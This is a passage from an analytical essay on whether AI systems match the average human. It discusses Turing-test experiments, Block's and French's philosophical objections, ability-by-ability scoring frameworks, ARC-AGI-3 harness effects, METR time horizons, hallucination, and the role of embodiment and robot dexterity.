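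They suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other experiments, but their own data give this little support. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to decide about the computer, close to the fixed time in Jones and Bergen's longer games, and the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right. The choice of machine seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by 2026, and it was instructed to use formal language with frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student. GPT-4o, also from the GPT-4 family, won only 21% of its games in Jones and Bergen's experiment when it had no persona.

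A Finnish experiment points the same way. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The judge put each question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, compared the two answers, and asked at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 wrong, and in the other three the judge was too unsure for the verdict to count. Leaving those three out, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so this is a small experiment and only a weak demonstration of sameness. But it makes it hard to believe that judges unmask any language model once they have enough time. (The long games contained fewer exchanges than one might think, about five each on average.)

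Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to do worse in Finnish. There is much less Finnish than English to train on, and the language Finns use with each other differs a lot from written Finnish. In earlier experiments of this type, even the children of Somali immigrants who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as members of the Finnish majority. This suggests that the test measures whether someone can pass as a member of a particular community, which humans can fail to do.

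The judges' own methods were part of the explanation. Half of them began by looking at language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Judgements made on this basis were wrong significantly more often than right. More conversation doesn't help judges, and can make them less accurate, when it supplies misleading evidence like this. Judges did better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings. They also did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, though that advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

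ChatGPT 5.2 had also written its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the same experiment description as the human players and asked it to write instructions that would make a language model convincing. They used what it wrote, adding only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the human's. Bergen's doubt about whether models can figure out how to appear human may therefore already be out of date, at least for a model that is asked to think about it.

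### Imitating somebody in particular

A machine that plays an invented person can make up a biography as it goes along. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) removes this freedom with a Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge knows the person being imitated. The researchers built a system using a language model and ten years of one author's private messages, and asked 20 of the author's friends and colleagues to judge. When the system played against the real author, the judges correctly identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it played against a friend who was also imitating the author, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

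Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. With 20 rounds, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also made impostors harder to detect. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask what somebody had given them for their birthday. Still, the comparison with friends is a good one, because the machine has to do as well as a human impostor, as in Turing's test. A supplier who has written to the same clerk for ten years knows the clerk much as these judges knew their friends, and is harder to fool than a stranger.

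Other researchers have changed what the judges see. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2022) used three language tasks, including word association, and three vision tasks. They describe the gap between people and machines as narrowing. Such tasks are useful because judges in a free conversation mostly make small talk and never learn whether a machine's vision resembles a person's. Results from one channel, such as language, don't automatically carry over to another, such as vision, or to tests in which the machine has a body.

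### Block's table of answers

Suppose a machine passed all of these tests for an hour at a time. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it might still have no intelligence at all. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that could be typed within an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. When the judge responds, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

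This machine would pass Turing's oral examination by looking up replies its programmers had already written, including what to say about spring days and winter's days. Block thought that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers and that the machine itself was about as intelligent as a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent.

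Nobody could build the table. Suppose a judge has just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is surely far too few. For a fifteen-minute game with 11 exchanges, the table needs an entry for each of the 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, sequences of messages the judge could send. An hour at the same pace takes 44 exchanges and 10¹³² entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew the numbers were absurd but didn't think it mattered, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to be correct for imaginary machines too.

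I think both sides are right here, about different questions.

Block's table shows that sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Sensible conversation can still be good evidence of intelligence, because the table is too large to fit inside the universe, so no real machine could store it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended the Turing test in roughly this way. A machine far too small to store the conversations must be working out its replies somehow, and if it replies sensibly for long enough, on subjects the judge picks, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

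The reply applies to the systems that have passed. The Llama model in Jones and Bergen's games consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even the fifteen-minute look-up table would need more than two billion trillion entries for each of those numbers, so the model can't be Block's machine. It must have some compact and fairly general way of producing replies. That way could still be very different from a human mind's, and as unfamiliar as the methods language models use for addition. Block's point that the process matters therefore still holds for anyone who wants to learn about people from the machine.

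### French's seagulls

The cognitive scientist Robert French had almost the opposite worry, that the test is too hard. In a 1990 paper he imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's philosophers decide that a machine can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail. The islanders' test detects only seagull-like flight, and French thought that Turing's test likewise detects only human-like thinking.

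French's argument relies on what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people have without being aware of them. The judge might ask how good "Flugly" would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers have an opinion about this, though few could say where they got it. The judge puts the same questions to a sample of people before the game, then checks during it which player's answers are closer to theirs. French argued that a machine could only get these right if it had experienced the world as people do, with a similar body and life, because the associations come from countless small experiences that nobody could program in.

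The best reply is that people leave traces of these associations in what they write, and language models learn from an enormous amount of it. A model has never owned a teddy bear, but its training text includes what many people call theirs. The experiments give this reply some support. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's judges asked, probably because so much has been written about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In the Finnish experiment, judgements based on physical surroundings and the senses were right exactly as often as they were wrong. French's view has some support too. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which the language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

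French thought his argument counted against the Turing test, since a machine could be intelligent and still fail. This is much less of a drawback for testing the claim that a machine will match an average human, because that claim is about thinking like one particular species. His questions also avoid the weaknesses that Jones and Bergen's judges showed. They compare the machine's answers with people's actual answers in a survey, rather than with a judge's idea of what people are like, and it is hard for a machine to hide behind a persona if it doesn't know which associations would give it away. The people surveyed would have to share the background of the person being imitated, since a real Finn might fail if compared with people from another country.

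The judges in these conversation experiments had no such survey to compare the answers with. Zhang and colleagues' word-association task comes closer to what French had in mind, although he wanted the judge to ask the same player many questions. If each answer independently favoured the truth by 1.1 to 1, fifty answers would make a judge 99% sure.

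## Testing a machine ability by ability

A judge who only chats with a machine learns little about how well it sees, plans or remembers. Psychologists assess people by testing each ability separately and reporting a set of scores, and two groups of researchers have proposed doing the same for machines.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of research on how people's test scores relate. This research relies on factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to repeat sentences well, the theory treats both as signs of one underlying ability. This produces a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing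 below it, and many narrow ones, such as rotating a shape in one's head, below those. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, at least loosely.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten broad abilities at 10% each, split each ability's 10% among narrower tasks, and added up the points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
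|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Part of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out rules, adapting when a rule changes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Making things up, some tests of fluency |
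| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, mazes, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, telling speech sounds apart |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and sums |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which schools teach, and 28 of the 70 points for everything else. It scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those came from handling images and sound, which Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-4 couldn't do at all.

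The 57% score doesn't describe current AI, because in August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher, for example on adaptation, where GPT-5 scored zero. Testers measure adaptation with a game in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this related to ARC-AGI-3, on which models improved enormously during 2026.

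### The botanist's name

It is less clear whether the score of zero for storing memories has changed. In one test, the tester tells the AI the names, ages, jobs and hobbies of several fictional people. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, disables external tools such as internet search, and asks which of them was the botanist. Other tests use a 3,000-word story, a limerick or an invented cipher. In another, a user tells the AI to always use the Oxford comma, and the tester checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder.

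An ordinary conversation doesn't change the numbers in a language model's network. Within a session the model can use everything in its context, the text it can take in at once, but a new session starts without that text. Engineers get around this by giving models very long contexts or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use one ability to make up for the lack of another. They say that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks.

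The clerk at the builders' merchant has workarounds too. She keeps a notebook of what each supplier prefers, and nobody takes that as a sign of amnesia. A machine that wrote good notes and knew when to consult them might serve her employer just as well. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, so a tester following their rules would probably take the notes away. Their score therefore looks like a test of ability alone, but it partly tests whether the machine uses the same mechanism as a person.

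### How much the total depends on the scoring

Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten abilities the same weight. They gave no extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, because they doubted that this correlation would hold in machines. They say that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights don't change GPT-5's total dramatically. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the total would fall from 57% to 51%. If storing memories counted for nothing, the total would rise to 63%.

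The decision to add up the scores matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, but adding lets a high score make up for a low one. A system could gain four points for transcribing speech, lose four for making things up, and have the same total. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, as the engine comparison suggests, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a crippling form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

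Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass marks by several standards. For logic puzzles and questions about what other people know, the pass mark is human accuracy. On Raven's matrices, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, a system gets no marks below the 50th percentile, half marks from the 50th to just under the 90th, and full marks from the 90th up. For science, a system needs top grades in the advanced exams that some American school pupils take, which roughly a fifth of candidates achieve. Other pass marks are round numbers, such as 80% on several tests of spatial reasoning, with no explanation of how an ordinary adult would do. Because of these cut-offs, a system that narrowly failed every test would get the same total as one that failed them all badly.

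An average adult wouldn't score 100% either. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and calculus with several variables, far beyond the Level 2 numeracy of the median adult in the OECD survey. One memory test requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, which most people would surely fail to do. Full marks for visual processing require producing a short video, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people need tools to produce complicated images, but include the task as a proxy for imagination. They give no total score for a person, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it is 57% of the way to the average human.

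### When the same question tests something else

Giving human tests to machines raises a deeper difficulty. Psychologists can use a short question to measure a broad ability in people because they know how people's scores on different questions correlate. They have much less reason to expect the same correlations in a neural network.

In one test of working memory, the tester gives the sequence "Dog, 7, Apple, 3, Chair" and asks for it back. A person who hears the sequence has to hold it in mind, but a language model still has all of it in its context, so for the model the test is more like copying from a sheet of paper. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text. This shows that they can use text in their context, but it is weak evidence that they have anything like the human ability the test was designed to measure.

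The mismatch can also make a machine look less capable than it is. Counting the r's in "raspberry" is a simple reading task for people, who see the letters. Models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a model could miscount the r's and still understand a novel. Burnell and colleagues treat reading these chunks as a separate kind of perception, which people don't have.

Machines may also have seen the questions before. Hendrycks and colleagues say companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests, and suggest rewording questions or writing new ones. That helps with memorised answers, but rewording the "Dog, 7, Apple" question would still leave the words in the model's context.

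### Google DeepMind's alternative

Burnell and colleagues published their framework at Google DeepMind in March 2026. They complain that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
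- metacognition, which means knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The last two of the ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. The list has no separate faculty for reading or mathematics, the two abilities in which GPT-5 got full marks. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues still want testers to record it.

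Testers would use several tasks for each faculty, keep the questions private, and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms in a sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system slightly worse than the median person might score at the 48th percentile, whereas it would score zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' version of Raven's matrices.

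The precision of the placement depends on the sample. If a system outscores 100 of 200 randomly chosen people, it could plausibly be anywhere from the 43rd to the 57th percentile of the population they represent. The placement is also uncertain because the same system can give very different results when a tester repeats a task. Burnell and colleagues admit that a task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure, so comparing machines with real people doesn't solve the "Dog, 7, Apple" problem.

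They want to measure what a system can do, however it does it, and would normally test it with its built-in tools. The machine with the notebook could therefore score above the median for memory on their test and zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

This design is better for testing a claim about the average human because it compares machines with a sample of real people, but so far it is only a design. Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of imaginary systems, and say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

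### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 partly fills the gap for learning with unfamiliar puzzles, which are simple games on a grid. Scores depend on how many levels the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff reviewed 160 of the models' attempts. In one common failure, the models saw correctly what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked.

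Part of the trouble turned out to be memory. A model can't play a game by itself, so testers use a harness, software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of its own past it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined how the harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the company's models. After each move, ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn.

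OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and, when the history became too long, replaced the old material with a summary instead of deleting it. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways itself and also found a large difference.

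ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap between Astra's two scores. The 62.7% is its best result with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% is its best with a harness that preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. In the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much the model reasoned before each move. In the other harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none". In games that both set-ups solved, the one with better memory was more than three times as fast.

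Each score suits a different comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies because it is the same for every model. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is a very large improvement in a short time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%, which combined the effects of a better model and a better harness.

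The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. A person who had to rely on a few notes after every move would presumably do worse too. ARC Prize partly disagrees, because it believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

With its reasoning preserved and set to the maximum, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median includes only people who finished the level, so it is a higher standard than the average player. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games. The result weakens the objection that AI always needs far more experience than a person, at least for learning a small game,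 but it doesn't show how much experience Astra needed during training to become such a quick learner.

The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not prove that it is AGI. The result is also not evidence against the score of zero for storing memories, because preserving the model's reasoning helps it during a game, while Hendrycks and colleagues' tests measure what a model remembers two days later in a new session.

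### Success half the time

A high test score can also hide unreliability, since a machine may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. AGI Society lists measures of how long a task an AI can complete on its own among its proposed tests of general intelligence. The best-known comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt them. Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person four hours, though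 the agent may finish it in ten minutes.

The two horizons can be far apart. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. For a four-hour task its odds are 1 to 1. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a task a quarter as long, so the 80% horizon is one hour. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. The length of task the agent can handle therefore depends on how much failure its employer will tolerate.

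An employer who wants to replace a dependable person will tolerate very few errors. If a clerk has twenty separate jobs to do in a day and gets each one right 99% of the time, she has a faultless day about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A machine that gets each job right 80% of the time has a faultless day about once in 87 days (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody can easily catch them. If a colleague can see at a glance that an invoice is wrong, the machine may still be useful, but it needs help that the clerk doesn't.

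METR's time horizons also compare agents with people skilled at the tasks. The median adult would fail most programming tasks of any length, so an agent can far outperform the average human on these tasks and still be much less dependable than people expect an average clerk to be.

It matters a lot whether the machine can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A clerk who isn't sure which supplier sent a delivery can say so and ask. Models are prone to hallucination, which means stating something false as fact. In 2025, GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding this. To earn them, a system had to give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, without looking anything up.

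Newer models still make things up. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model came first on a test of factual recall and hallucination, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. In the original version of this test, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. If the current version works the same way, a model could score 54 by giving 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones out of 100, or by giving 54 right answers and declining the other 46 questions. The second model would be much more reliable. An average adult who honestly said "I don't know" to almost every question would score about zero, so Gemini could easily outscore her and still need its answers checked more than hers.

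### Better at most things

AGI Society quotes OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can use an ordinary computer. Because each percentage depends on how hard the test is, the gap doesn't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer. The average adult would probably score zero on the first test and could do many everyday computer tasks, so only a comparison with people would show how uneven Astra's abilities are in human terms.

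Suppose that comparison, made on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, showed that a machine outperformed 99% of adults on nine of them but only 10% on learning. Its average percentile would be about 90. It still wouldn't match the average human, because the median adult would be a better learner. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' memory questions, the AI has to format a balance sheet "to match the new standard discussed this week". If the machine has retained nothing of that discussion, it can't use reasoning and mathematics to work out which standard the firm chose. Somebody has to explain it again, or build a system of notes that works as well as the clerk's memory.

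If the machine's other nine abilities don't get worse, they will still be at the 99th percentile when its learning reaches the 50th. The first machine to at least match the median adult in all ten abilities would then be far better than that adult in most of them.

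## Whether a body is part of the match

A machine could match the median adult on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test and still be unable to take a box off a shelf. They left out motor skills and the sense of touch because they wanted to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Whether the shelf matters depends on which of three scopes the claim has. The narrowest covers only what a person can do in text, as in Turing's game. A wider one covers all the work that person can do at a computer, including phone calls and accounting software, which is roughly what the expert panel's definition requires. The widest covers everything a person does, including physical tasks. The claim about the average human has this widest scope, which is the only one that includes the clerk's work in the stockroom. A forecaster who has computer work in mind could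 announce a match years before any machine can do that work.

### The Total Turing Test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) proposed a test for the widest scope, the Total Turing Test. To pass, a machine must do everything that people can do "in the real world of objects and people", in a way that people can't tell apart from a human's. It has to talk like a person and also recognise, handle and describe things like one. It doesn't have to be as clever as Einstein or look like a person. Harnad thought that likeable film robots had already taught audiences not to mind a metal face.

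One of Harnad's reasons is that people do much more than exchange messages. Another is that some words have to get their meaning from experience of the things they refer to, because anyone who tried to learn a language using only a dictionary in that language would go from one unknown word to the next. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. He concluded that a machine would probably need to be able to see and handle objects even to pass the typed test, although the judges would never check for that ability. Evolution also seemed to support this, since many animals find their way around the world without language, and he knew of none that has language but can't do so.

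Robert French, who imagined the island of seagulls, went further in *Peeking Behind the Screen*. He argued that a rigorous typed test is already so hard that only something with a human life and an essentially human body could pass it. Adding physical tasks would then be pointless, because the typed test would already exclude everything else.

Both arguments have looked weaker since judges mistook language models for people, even though the models have never handled anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has spent forty years building machines that act in the physical world, concedes in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that these models became proficient in language without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. But Harnad and French had much harder tests in mind than a few minutes of small talk, and a long test that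 included French's questions about associations could still show that they were right.

Harnad also wanted a test that would withstand the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Suppose a computer converses in written Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a native speaker, just by following rules about which symbols to send in reply to others. Searle, who knew no Chinese, could follow the same rules by hand and still not understand a word. He would be doing everything the computer does, so following the rules can't be enough for understanding.

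Now suppose the machine is a robot and the question is whether it sees. To do everything the robot does, Searle has to do the work of its cameras as well. If someone hands him only the cameras' output, he is leaving out part of what the robot does, so his failure to see anything doesn't show that the robot can't see. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them. The thought experiment therefore fails against a robot in both cases. That doesn't show that the robot sees, and Harnad accepts that no test of behaviour can guarantee that something has a mind.

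His remaining reason matters most to anyone who hopes to learn about people from the machine. A physicist who had to explain only how some objects move in some situations could invent many wrong laws that fit. Each additional motion the laws must explain rules some of them out. Similarly, there may be many ways to build a machine that adds or chats like a person, but far fewer to build one that does everything a person does.

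Harnad later ranked the tests in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, with typed conversation at T2, the robot at T3 and a match of the internal workings at T4. He had guessed in 1991 that T4, a very strict mechanism match, would be unnecessary because the robot test would already have ruled out nearly all the wrong designs. Nobody can check this until a robot can pass T3. The language models that add by unfamiliar methods don't refute his guess, since addition is the kind of narrow task he expected many designs to manage.

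### The alien on the radio

In a *Nature* commentary of early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that present AI already has general intelligence and that its lack of a body is no objection. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to them by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, which did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that motor abilities are "separable from general intelligence" and that critics who demand a body are biased, because they demand it only of AI.

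In the discussion below the article, Will Conner objected that the point of the argument for a body is that a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it needs a body as such. He also pointed out that Hawking had a body. Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but he grew up able to move, so it doesn't show that intelligence can develop in something that has never been able to move.

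However, a machine can get feedback without a body. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats a distinction Brooks has drawn since 1991 between being situated, which means responding to the here and now of the world, and being embodied, which means having a body whose actions immediately affect what the machine senses. A robot face that chats with a visitor and reacts to her expressions is situated but hardly embodied. An AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again also gets feedback, though only from a computer. Conner's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a system that only answers questions, but a weaker reason to insist on a body.

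Daniel Story's objection, in the same discussion, is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and motor control looks like one of those tasks. Story says the alien on the radio may be intelligent but lacks something the definition requires. Chen and colleagues could reply that "almost" allows an exception, though this would be a large one. The claim about the average human has no "almost" in it, so if motor control is a kind of thinking, no machine without it can be cognitively indistinguishable from a person.

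Hendrycks and colleagues' reason for leaving out movement suggests that a clumsy robot has a bad body rather than a bad mind. Remote control can test this. Ken Goldberg (2025) describes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* how human trainers repeatedly steer robots through a task, such as folding a towel, to collect training data. If the trainer fails, the cause may be the robot's arms or her inability to feel what the robot is touching. If she can fold the towel and the robot's own controller can't, the arms are good enough and the controller is at fault. Trainers can do such tasks with robots' arms, so at least part of what robots lack belongs to the mind.

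### Why laundry is harder than an examination

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so far that people don't notice how difficult they are, while abstract reasoning is much more recent. Examinations also remove much of what makes ordinary life difficult, because the questions are already in words, they stay the same while the candidate thinks, and a wrong answer does no physical damage.

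Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has drawn up fifteen challenges for household robots that an eight-year-old could do. In one, the robot must hang up a man's shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

Brooks thinks that robots won't learn to do such things without a far better sense of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips, she fumbles several attempts and takes four times as long, although she can see what she is doing and still feels the forces in her muscles.

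The film shows what happens to someone who loses her sense of touch after a lifetime of relying on it. One reader of Brooks's essay pointed out that a machine might learn the same tasks from quite different inputs. Another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and find the right object without looking. A robot could be useful without that ability, but it couldn't do everything an ordinary person does.

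Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoid robots, plan to train them largely on videos of people at work. The precedent is language, where learning from enormous amounts of data worked better than anyone's theory. Brooks replies that this success depended on a long history of engineering signals to carry speech, pictures and language between people. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had already turned speech into symbols. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so a video of someone lighting a match omits much of what she feels.

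Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and asks when. He writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the training data of a large model that handles text and images. (At four words a second, without sleep, that would be some 13 trillion words.) He takes the figure from a researcher at Physical Intelligence, a company that is trying to close the gap between the data available for robots and the data available for such models. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the motors, which is rarer. In August 2025 the largest reported collection held about one year's worth. At that rate, Goldberg writes, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT is 100,000 years away.

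This measures the size of the gap better than it predicts a date, because the rate of data collection will change. If collectors started with one year's worth of data and doubled their output annually, they would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁶ = 131,071). Ten thousand robots recording day and night would need ten years. It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models did.

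Goldberg sees no easy shortcut to training robots to handle objects. Simulated practice works for flying, walking and even backflips, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful in narrow jobs, where they can collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting parcels. That is a real achievement, but it also means he has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends.

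### What general-purpose robots did in 2026

The companies that train robot foundation models, single networks meant to control many robots at many tasks, answer that skills have begun to transfer between tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which introduced a model of that name in April, reports "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning the ability to recombine skills from several tasks to do something not in the training data. The company also says that the model can follow instructions in unfamiliar surroundings, including for multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances.

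According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 did as well as the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot for which nobody had collected folding data. If developers can train one robot on recordings from another, the gap that Goldberg describes may be easier to close than one would expect from the raw totals.

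An earlier model, π0.5, gives some idea of how much such sharing helps. Its training included only about 400 hours of recordings from the type of mobile robot used in the tests. Physical Intelligence found that, on tests resembling its training data, the model followed instructions 86% of the time and succeeded 83% of the time. A version trained without the recordings from stationary robots in other homes followed instructions 66% of the time. In December 2025 the company also described how its models begin to learn from videos of people as the models grow larger, which is directly relevant to Brooks's doubts about video.

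People still helped a good deal. One early experiment with an air fryer succeeded only 5% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can…*. A clerk may also need someone to show her how an appliance works, but she would probably not fail 95% of the time because of the wording. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published a report from a customer whose robots pack orders. The customer described higher success rates and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people were still intervening remotely. The tasks were also short. In March the company presented a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes as an advance.

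All these figures come from the developer or its customers, not from an independent test. Folding T-shirts also suits robots that have no sense of touch. Holson points out that it takes little force, a hand that only opens and closes, and a precision of one to three centimetres. A robot that folds laundry well may still be very bad at fastening a button. In a December 2025 post, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence said it had solved a series of "very difficult manipulation challenge tasks". That would be better evidence against Brooks, but the company used fine-tuning, or further training for particular tasks, which an eight-year-old doesn't need in order to handle an unfamiliar shirt.

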